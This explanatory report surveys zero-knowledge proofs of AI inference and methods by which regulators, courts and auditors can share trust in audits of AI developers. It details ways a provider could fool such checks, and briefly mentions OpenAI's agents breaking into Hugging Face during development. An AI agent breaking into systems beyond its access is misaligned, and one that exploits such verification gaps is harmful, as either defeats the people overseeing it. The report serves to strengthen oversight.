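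The prover reaches this speed by handling 24 requests together. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that each batch takes 221 to 226 seconds, so a customer might get a reply at once and its proof nearly four minutes later. A single request runs at about 17 tokens a second, or about a minute for a full window.

Proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing prompts with the same model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The ratio may be lower when replies are included, because generating a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt. At 72 times, the lower of Help Net Security's two figures, proving one request in a hundred would add about 72% to the GPU time needed to process all the prompts. The provider would also have to be unable to predict which requests will be proved, or it could cheat on the others.

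Earlier systems were much slower. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Infobae. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of GPU time for as many tokens when it works in batches. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code.

The 1,024-token limit is a bigger obstacle to everyday use than the speed, because many conversations and almost all long documents exceed it. FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that how long a proof takes to produce might leak information about the weights.

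### Two verifiers and three descriptions

FlashProve comes with a C++ program for checking proofs in daily use and a slower one written in Lean, the language in which the team also proved the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge. Help Net Security explains that the Lean proofs guarantee that the slower verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two programs agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier works. The guarantee still doesn't cover the C++ verifier, because a forger would look for an input that the tests missed, so someone with a lot at stake can run the Lean verifier instead.

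The team also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions of FlashProve, and does not promise that they match. A person has to read the Lean statements to check whether they describe the intended protocol, and the release includes a visual tool for this. The prover has no formal proof of correctness. A mistake in it could make honest proofs fail or expose the weights, but could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

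The guarantee also depends on Lean itself. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), links to two reports from August 2026 on soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Such a bug can let Lean accept a false theorem. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. A regulator who relies on FlashProve's theorems could ask for this recheck, though the bugs don't suggest that those theorems are wrong.

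### Why rounding matters

AI services normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every step. The answer can therefore depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100 and four copies of 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and adding 100 gives 101.6, which rounds to 102.

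If this total is the score of one token and another token scores 101, the order of addition decides which token the model picks. Solberg points out that the order can change with the software and the number of requests a chip processes together, and that one changed token changes all the later ones. So the model the provider serves is not a single fixed calculation that a proof can refer to.

FlashProve avoids the problem by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and always picks the token with the highest score. This version has one right answer to each request, but it differs slightly from the model an ordinary service runs. Anthropic's researchers compared it with 192 stored replies from floating-point inference, and Ticong reports that none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. They scored the replies without running the full cryptographic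 check, so the test measured how well the two versions agree, not how well the proof system works.

The result is less surprising given how often FlashProve's top choice differs from the 16-bit model's. According to Solberg, they differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of ordinary text and 9.4% in another. If disagreements occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts.

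An honest provider that serves the floating-point model will therefore usually fail an exact check, so failure is not evidence of cheating. The provider can loosen the check to accept tokens other than the top choice, within set limits. But then a passing proof no longer establishes how the provider generated the text, because another model or a person could have chosen among the permitted tokens.

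Proving only the replies that match also leaks information. Whether a reply matches depends on hidden values inside the model, so each refusal to supply a proof reveals a little about them. Song argues that any nonzero refusal rate defeats strict zero knowledge after enough requests.

The remaining option is to serve the whole-number model to customers, which lowers quality somewhat. Solberg measured this loss for Sable. On a standard text collection, the whole-number version of one model had the same top choice as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Tests of knowledge and arithmetic on two other models showed a much smaller effect, at most 1.7 percentage points. Safety evaluations should still test the version that the proofs cover, because results for the floating-point original may not apply to it exactly.

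### Other ways to prove a reply

*DeepProve* takes a similar approach to FlashProve on smaller models. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) present it as the first system to prove every generated token of a reply efficiently and in zero knowledge. It certifies the finished sequence instead of encoding the whole token-by-token process of generation, which makes the proof much smaller. It proves about 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and about 86 on Gemma 3, and checking takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

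In Solberg's comparison, Sable proves more about each reply than FlashProve does. Sable's proof covers all the generated tokens and the rule for stopping. It also covers random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their replies, by deriving the random numbers from a value that the customer supplies. FlashProve does not check sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes its check as a shorter reply. Solberg also acknowledges FlashProve's advantages, including smaller proofs and a machine-checked protocol.

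Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, and proving them takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software needs to process them. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Sable's main disadvantage is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore intends it for models whose weights are already public. It is also meant for auditors who can handle proofs of over 100 megabytes. Its stated error is 2^−103 per round, assuming a random oracle. By the linear bound given earlier, a cheating prover who makes 2^64 attempts would succeed with probability about 2^−39.

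FlashProve-Next, Song's separate project, is meant to prove the floating-point model as the provider serves it. The provider records values during normal operation and commits to them afterwards. The proof then checks random pieces of the computation, each against its recorded inputs, and allows for the rounding error that the piece could have produced. Errors cannot build up from one piece to the next, because each check starts from recorded values. In tests on five models, about 3.8 million checks on honest computation produced no false rejections.

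| System | Main test | Version of the model | Zero knowledge | Proving speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | whole numbers | yes | 110 tokens a second | public code, protocol proofs in Lean |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | adapted for proving, with no significant loss of accuracy reported | yes | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | conference paper |
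| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | whole numbers | no | 44 tokens a second | public code, written security analysis |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | floating point, checked by sampling | incomplete for the newest prover | 450 seconds for one proof | public code, Lean proofs of parts, one author |

The speeds are not directly comparable because the models and hardware differ. FlashProve-Next has the most useful aim, but its evidence is so far the weakest. Its 450-second proof was for a very small model and took its challenges from an external seed, so an outsider would have to trust the source of that seed. Song also leaves open whether the newest prover has a simulator, which is required for it to be zero-knowledge as claimed.

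### Replies that are partly wrong

With FlashProve-Next's default thresholds of one half, a provider could replace 249 tokens of a 500-token reply every time and still pass.

Song chose these thresholds to catch providers who want to save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model, or reducing the precision of all the large matrix calculations, makes every piece of the computation wrong under Song's proposed method of counting errors. A provider that replaced slightly less than half of the tokens would have to keep two models running and would save less than half of the cost.

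This reasoning does not apply to someone who wants to change what the reply says. Suppose the model writes that a chemical is "not safe" and an intruder deletes "not". The model can continue from the altered sentence, so the intruder breaks the sampling rule at only one or two positions out of several hundred. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work and would still permit 49 wrong tokens out of 500. Song says that the system does not protect against small changes to the output. An intruder on the server is one of the two dangers that FlashProve is meant to address, so the two systems are not interchangeable.

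Some ways of saving computation also stay below the thresholds. A provider could set the model's internal record of the prompt to zero after the first few layers, and the computation would be formally consistent from then on. Song estimates that doing this after layer 6 of an 80-layer model would skip 92% of the work on the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Nobody has measured how this affects the quality of replies. Song considers the trick exotic because its only use is to deceive the proof system, but a provider with enough to gain might build it anyway.

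Even for computation above the thresholds, the proof shows only that the provider holds a record of a computation that follows the rules and leads to the reply. It does not show which machine did the work or when. A provider could have created the record afterwards, but Song notes that this would take at least as much work as providing the service honestly.

### How close this is to use

Two months before FlashProve appeared, Ansari (2026) published a scale in *Beyond Training* for judging whether methods of overseeing AI services are ready. A method "requires R&D" if key components are missing, which Ansari takes to mean roughly five to ten years of work. It is "near-term", or two to three years away, if the technology exists and only needs integration or scaling up. Ansari examined twenty methods and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI service itself.

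The November results move proofs of inference closer to the "near-term" level for short requests. The basic components now exist for a model with 400 billion weights, and the soundness of such a proof does not depend on the provider's cooperation. But no system has yet combined long conversations, ordinary floating-point serving, random sampling, hidden weights and a strict check of every token, and doing so still looks like a research problem. FlashProve is an unmaintained prototype, and Ticong found no announcement that Anthropic would use it in its own services.

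The prospects are better for the narrower task of showing which version of a model is running. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes this as "technically tractable with current methods". It adds that AI developers have their own reason to want such proofs, which could reveal tampering by insiders.

### What a valid proof establishes

If the verifier is correct and the hash function behaves as the security analysis assumes, a valid FlashProve proof in the default mode shows an auditor that the committed weights, run in integer arithmetic on the stated text, produce the stated next token.

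A reply can be false even when the proof is valid. If a model wrongly states that a bridge is safe, the proof shows only that the model produced that statement. The proof also doesn't cover text outside the positions it checks. If the provider adds hidden instructions to the customer's request, the model answers a different request from the one the customer sent. FlashProve-Next includes hidden instructions in the provider's commitment, so the provider cannot change them unnoticed.

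A proof identifies the model only by a commitment, so a provider could commit to a cheap model and label it as an expensive one. Ticong therefore stresses that customers must get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. Sable makes this easier when the weights are public, because anyone can compute the commitment from them. When the weights are secret, an evaluator could demand proofs during its tests and record the commitment they refer to. If customers later receive proofs with the same commitment, their replies come from the weights the evaluator tested.

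That link lasts only as long as the commitment, and FlashProve's expires after about 16 million requests. Solberg gives the exact limit as 688,127 batches and connects it to the commitment's hiding of the weights. A small example shows how repeated proofs can expose what a commitment hides. Suppose a provider hides the weight 5 by picking a random slope, 3, and committing to the points of the line 5 + 3X modulo 17. If a proof opens the point at X = 2, readers see 11, which is consistent with every possible weight. If a later proof opens the point at X = 4, they see 0 and can calculate the line and the weight from the two points. A real commitment contains much more randomness, but still a limited amount.

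A service that answers a hundred requests a second would reach FlashProve's limit in less than two days. The provider then has to publish a new commitment, which looks unrelated to the old one even if the weights are the same. Either the provider must prove that the weights have not changed, or someone the customers trust must confirm it.

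## How institutions can share trust in an AI result

Suppose a developer logs 10,000 runs of an AI agent and claims that almost none went wrong. An auditor picks some runs at random, examines them, finds nothing wrong and is convinced. A foreign regulator, a court and a second auditor two years later must decide whether to rely on this result. None of them saw how the first auditor picked the runs. A developer who knew the picks in advance could have cleaned up those runs and left the others alone.

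This question became practical for AI companies in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive such access by 15 October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

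Anthropic says it cannot publish all the evidence on its models' safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets. Evaluators see that evidence, and everyone else has to decide how much to trust their conclusions.

### Forty-four checks or 307

Suppose that 10% of the logged runs are bad. Each random check misses the bad runs with probability 0.9, so k checks all miss them with probability 0.9^k, and 44 checks are enough to bring this below 1%. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) does the same calculation in reverse for replayed runs of AI agents. If 50 random checks all pass, at most about 9% of the runs are bad, with 99% confidence.

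The figure of 44 holds only if the developer committed to the log before anyone drew the sample. The developer can commit to it by publishing the root of a hash tree over all 10,000 runs.

If the sample comes from a hash of that root instead, the developer can grind by changing something harmless, such as the time recorded for one run. With 44 checks, it needs about 103 variants on average to find a sample without a bad run. If it can try 2^40 variants, the number of checks must satisfy

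2^40 · 0.9^k < 0.01,

which gives k = 307. At a billion variants a second, 2^40 attempts take about 18 minutes. Guarding against 2^64 attempts would take 465 checks.

If a program can recognise a bad run, the extra checks may add very little work. If an expert has to spend an hour on each run, 44 checks take about one working week and 307 take nearly eight. Neither sample is likely to catch a rare disaster. If only one of the 10,000 runs is bad, 44 checks have a 0.44% chance of finding it and 307 have about a 3% chance.

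### Repeating the audit

An institution that checks the result later doesn't have to trust anyone else's challenges if it draws its own 44 runs from the same log. The regulator, the court and the later auditor would examine 132 runs in total. They would need the developer to keep the log and open the runs they choose. They would also need the original root to confirm that the log hasn't changed.

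The developer may not be willing to take part in a new proof for every verifier. Ngo and Kim point out that an interactive proof about machine learning can require the developer to rerun an intensive computation each time. If the developer does this only once, all other users have to trust the one verifier that took part.

Repeating the audit is even harder if the first auditor questioned the live system instead of a log. Many models give different answers to the same question, even with random sampling turned off. Zhou compared repeated answers from nine models, character by character. On average, 98.7% of the characters matched for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. A later auditor who gets a different answer may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer changed the model.

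Some of what an evaluator sees inside a company cannot be repeated. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. An auditor who arrives after release can study the records of that period but cannot question the people and models as they were then.

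### Relying on the auditor's word

The auditor can instead sign a report that states how it drew the sample and what it found. Anyone who reads the report later has to trust the auditor's honesty and competence. The signature lets a court call the auditor as a witness, an option the court doesn't have when a hash function picks the sample.

Someone who relies on an auditor's report later must also trust that the auditor was free to write what it thought. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators publish.

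Both companies gave Reuters a different account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

Apollo Research's published terms for its work at OpenAI show what this means for a reader. Six of its staff will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so and explain how this limits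 their conclusions. A foreign regulator can then see where evidence is missing, but not what it was. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Business ties can also weaken testimony. The consultancy Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which also pays for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators, which said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

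An evaluator's report is easier to rely on if the developer put the claim being tested in writing beforehand. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this approach, in which evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's safety claims and publish the results. Someone who reads the report later can then compare the evaluator's conclusion with the original claim, much as someone checking a proof compares it with the statement it is meant to prove.

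### Tossing the challenge jointly

The institutions that want to rely on the audit can choose the challenge together, so that none has to trust another's random numbers. Suppose the auditor, the regulator and an expert appointed by the court each pick a number from 0 to 9,999, and their numbers are 4,120, 870 and 6,550. The total, 11,540, leaves a remainder of 1,540 when divided by 10,000, so they examine run 1,540. If even one of them picks at random and independently of the others, every run is equally likely to be chosen.

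They can't simply announce the numbers in turn. If the expert heard 4,120 and 870 first and wanted to steer the check to run 2,000, the expert could announce 7,010. They therefore commit to their numbers before revealing them:

1. The developer publishes the root of the log.
2. Each institution picks a number and publishes a hash of its name, the number and a long random string. Without the string, the others could find the number by trying all 10,000 possibilities.
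3. When all the hashes are public, each institution reveals its number and string, and the others check them against the hash.
4. They add the numbers and take the remainder.

In practice, each institution would contribute a long random seed, and a program would derive all 44 positions from the combined seeds. Manuel Blum described a two-party version in 1981 as a way to toss a coin by telephone.

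The last institution to reveal its seed can work out the result before anyone else and then withhold the seed. If the others go on without it, that institution has in effect chosen between two samples. An institution secretly working for the developer could use this choice to raise the chance of missing all the bad runs from 0.97% to 1.9%. Three such institutions that wait until the end could choose among eight samples, which raises the chance to 7.5%. If the group restarted the whole procedure after every refusal, one dishonest member could keep refusing until it got a sample that missed all the bad runs.

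Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can remove this advantage completely unless a majority of the participants are honest. With an honest majority, each institution can split its seed into pieces and give one to every other institution, so that any majority can reconstruct a missing seed. Otherwise, the institutions need a way to penalize any member that refuses to reveal its seed.

The later auditor took no part in the toss, so it must trust that at least one of the three participants was honest. If all three worked for the developer, they could have invented the whole record afterwards. Trust is easier if the participants have opposing interests. For example, a regulator in a rival country has little reason to help the developer cheat.

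### Using a public beacon

Institutions can get a challenge from a randomness beacon without holding a meeting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, runs one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Everyone agrees in advance to use the value for noon on a certain day, and the developer publishes the root of its log by eleven. After noon, anyone can work out which 44 runs the developer has to open.

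A latecomer can repeat this calculation years later using the value in the beacon's archive. It must trust that the beacon's operator did not choose that value to suit the developer or reveal it early. It also needs evidence that the root existed before noon, such as signed timestamps from several independent services.

As with any outside challenge, the parties must name the minute in advance and accept only one log. A day has 1,440 values, one per minute, and about 14 of them would give a sample that misses every bad run.

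In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose strict rules for a similar audit of AI training. If the developer stops cooperating after the challenge becomes public, or cannot open a selected part of the log, the auditor treats this as non-compliance and never draws a replacement sample. Otherwise, a developer could claim it had lost exactly the runs that would have exposed it.

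Institutions that don't fully trust the beacon can hash its value together with their own joint seed. The result is unpredictable if either the operator or at least one institution is honest.

### Proofs and signed hardware reports

An institution that checks a Fiat–Shamir proof later relies on the hash function, the checking software and an accurate statement of the claim, and doesn't have to trust any other institution or a timestamp. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes such proofs for company audits and treats them as evidence that an auditor uses to judge compliance. A proof can show that an approved model produced a result from approved data, but the regulator still has to decide whether the law allows that use of the model.

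The proof also needs a written test for what counts as a bad run. The developer can either open the 307 runs to everyone or prove in zero knowledge that none of them is bad by that test. The developer can't prove that an expert would have found nothing to worry about unless the expert takes part.

Hardware attestation relies on a computer chip that keeps programs in a protected area and signs reports about them. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies it to public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report that contains this number and a hash of the software it loaded. The auditor then checks three things:

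- that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key,
- that the hash matches the approved software, and
- that the random number is the one it sent, so the report isn't an old one.

For each application, the agency keeps a signed record that links the original document, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An appeals board can check this record later without seeing the model. Bicakci stresses that the record shows which model processed which document, but not whether the decision was fair.

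A report of this kind can convince outsiders, unlike the transcript of a live audit, because the auditor doesn't have the chip's key and could not have forged it. The random number shows only the auditor who chose it that the report is recent, so anyone who reads it later needs other evidence of its date. If the chip also draws the sample of runs, the developer might restart it until it draws a favourable one. An outside challenge prevents this.

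Everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering, even though the developer usually owns the machine and can open it. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to recover signing keys from such systems by tapping the memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make the chips, which is a weakness in a treaty between states that do not trust each other's suppliers. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

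| Arrangement | Checks in the example | Whom or what a latecomer must trust | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the audit | 44 for each institution | its own random choices | the developer refuses, or the log or model no longer exists |
| Signed testimony | 44 | the auditor, and its freedom to report | collusion, mistakes, redactions |
| Joint challenge | 44 | at least one participant | the last to reveal refuses, or all collude |
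| Beacon | 44 | the operator, and proof that the log came first | an early leak, a choice among several logs or minutes |
| Fiat–Shamir proof | 307 | the hash function, the software and the statement | more grinding than planned, omissions from the hash |
| Hardware attestation | 44, if the challenge comes from outside | the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of its key | a stolen key, approved software with a flaw |

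Institutions can combine several of these methods. An auditor could use a beacon to draw the sample and sign a report on the runs it examined. A foreign regulator would then have to trust the auditor's judgement of those runs, but not its choice of which runs to examine.

### Proofs for one auditor

Public checking is unwanted when the check would reveal something harmful. For example, a company may need to show an auditor, but not the public, how its agent handled a customer's confidential request.

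Zhou proposes private proofs for AI agents that act on behalf of companies. A replay service gives the declared model the same input again, and the agent's operator proves that the new output is close enough to the recorded one. The auditor sees neither output. The proof is tied to the auditor's public key, so only that auditor can check it. A proof takes between 0.17 and 0.75 seconds to produce, depending on the length of the output, and about a millisecond to check. It is this fast because it shows only that two texts are similar and doesn't cover the model's computation. The auditor therefore has to trust the replay service's claim that the second text came from the declared model.

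Zhou gives two reasons for tying the proof to one auditor. It prevents an agent from taking the same proof to one auditor after another until it finds a lenient one, and it prevents anyone from using the proof as evidence outside the audit. The first reason holds only if someone other than the agent assigns the auditor, because an agent that could choose the key would address its proof to a lenient auditor from the start.

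The proof is weak evidence in court, because the auditor could have forged it. Zhou's proposal therefore includes a separate record of the agents' messages. Both sides sign a hash of each message, and each entry includes the hash of the one before it. The messages normally stay private, but in a dispute the parties can disclose them, and a court can check them against the hashes. This lets a company keep its audits confidential and still have lasting evidence of what its agents did.

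### Certificates that depend on the checker's data

A proof that a developer trained a model correctly on its own data may be of little use to a regulator in a country with a different population. Ngo and Kim designed their certificates for this case, and users check them against their own data.

The certificates cover algorithms that learn through statistical queries, such as a query for the model's average error. Each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones, so a long series of queries can gradually overfit to chance patterns in the data. Preventing this takes more data, and with the best methods the amount needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries.

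The certificate contains the answers that the developer obtained. If the algorithm uses no random numbers, these answers determine every question it asked. A user can therefore work out the complete list before collecting any data, then test all the answers at once. Since the questions can't adapt to this new data, the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of their number. For 10,000 questions, the square root is 100 and the natural logarithm is about 9. (The actual amounts also depend on the required accuracy.)

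Suppose one answer in a lender's certificate is that 20% of borrowers miss a payment, and the permitted difference is two percentage points. A regulator whose own data give 21% accepts this answer, and one whose data give 31% rejects it, each correctly for its own population. If all the answers pass a regulator's check, the result is very likely valid for that regulator's population, even though the lender used different data.

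The foreign regulator should therefore run the check itself instead of citing another regulator's acceptance. This saves data but not much computation, because the regulator still has to simulate the learning algorithm. Ngo and Kim also show that the regulator can protect the privacy of the people in its data while needing almost no additional data.

For algorithms that use random numbers, the certificate takes them from a Fiat–Shamir hash, so the limits on repeated attempts apply again.

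### Checks that need outside judgement

Some checks depend on a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test, which no program can calculate. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) treat such a source as a shared oracle, which both the prover and the verifier can query. They ask whether a developer can prove that its secret data pass the oracle's check without revealing the data. A drug company, for example, may want to show a partner that an AI-designed molecule passes several laboratory tests while keeping its structure secret.

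They prove that no method works for every claim of this kind, even if the verifier has much more time than the original computation needed. A small version of their example has eight possible molecules and three tests, with every result as random as a coin toss. The company claims to know a molecule that passes all three tests, but in about 34% of cases none exists.

A dishonest company can pick any molecule, pretend it passed, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest company. The partner can detect this only by submitting that molecule's structure to the laboratory. Any procedure that reliably catches the dishonest company must therefore also lead the partner to the honest company's secret. With realistic numbers of molecules, the partner could never have found that secret by itself. The same obstacle applies to debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue before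 a judge.

The problem disappears if the laboratory signs each answer together with the question. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed results that meet the partner's conditions. The partner needs only the laboratory's public key and doesn't have to send the laboratory any questions. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every such computation if collision-resistant hash functions exist. The proofs are also quick to check. But everyone has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to keep its key safe, and the laboratory sees the company's questions.

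In the audit of logged runs, a panel of experts could sign its verdict on each run in the sample. The developer could then prove to the foreign regulator that the panel found all 44 acceptable, without showing the regulator any of the runs. The theory assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but human experts may not. A developer could then grind by resubmitting a run until the panel approved it, so the panel should sign only one verdict per run.

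### Inspecting warheads and training runs

Arms inspectors faced a similar problem before AI developers did. Under a disarmament treaty, a country might present warheads for dismantling, and the inspectors must confirm they are real without learning how to build one. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a zero-knowledge method in *Nature* that compares each warhead with one the inspectors already accept as genuine.

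Detectors behind the warhead count the neutrons that pass through it. These counts alone would reveal the design, so the host country secretly preloads the detectors with counts of its own. Suppose a real warhead adds 300, 700 and 450 counts at three detectors. The host preloads 700, 300 and 550, so the inspectors read 1,000 at each. A fake that adds 900 at the second detector produces a reading of 1,200 there. The random variation in the readings doesn't reveal the design either, because the variation depends only on the total.

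The host could cheat by preparing preloads that fit the fake. To prevent this, it must supply two sets that it claims are identical, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with the reference and which with the warhead under test. If one set fits the real warhead and the other fits the fake, the inspectors will pair them with the wrong warheads half the time, and both readings will come out wrong. Seven rounds reduce the host's chance of success to less than 1%. The 2014 results came from computer simulations, and a Princeton team tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes in 2016.

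The inspectors leave with a list of identical numbers that anyone could have written, so a third country must either trust the inspectors or take part in the random choice.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to give states a comparable way to check the training of large AI models. Rules such as the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which is 10^25 calculations, currently depend on what developers report. The proposed audit has four stages:

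1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's design, data and starting weights. The auditor publishes a commitment to a secret random seed.
2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of the values at each step, linked in a chain. A device that the auditor controls records hashes of the traffic between the developer's machines, so that the developer can't invent a computation that never took place.
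3. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain, which fixes the record.
4. The auditor reveals the seed, which selects the steps to check. The developer proves in zero knowledge that it carried out those steps as promised.

The seed has to stay secret throughout training, which may take months, and a rival state may suspect the auditor of leaking it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allow a beacon in a version that audits training in shorter periods. A beacon value is harder to leak because it doesn't have to exist until the developer has fixed the record. The two states could also each contribute a seed.

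With 1,000 sampled steps, a developer that altered 1% of all steps would have about a 0.004% chance of escaping detection. If it altered a single step in a run of a million, it would escape 99.9% of the time. The method therefore suits a treaty that limits total computation, since a developer has to break such a limit on a large scale to gain much. It is less suited to enforcing a ban on small changes to the training data.

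This is still a research plan. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable trial version is about three years away. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which are both common in current systems. They also note that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation used to adjust a model's weights, for a model with even a million weights. States would still need other means, such as intelligence or inspections, to find data centres that a developer had not declared.
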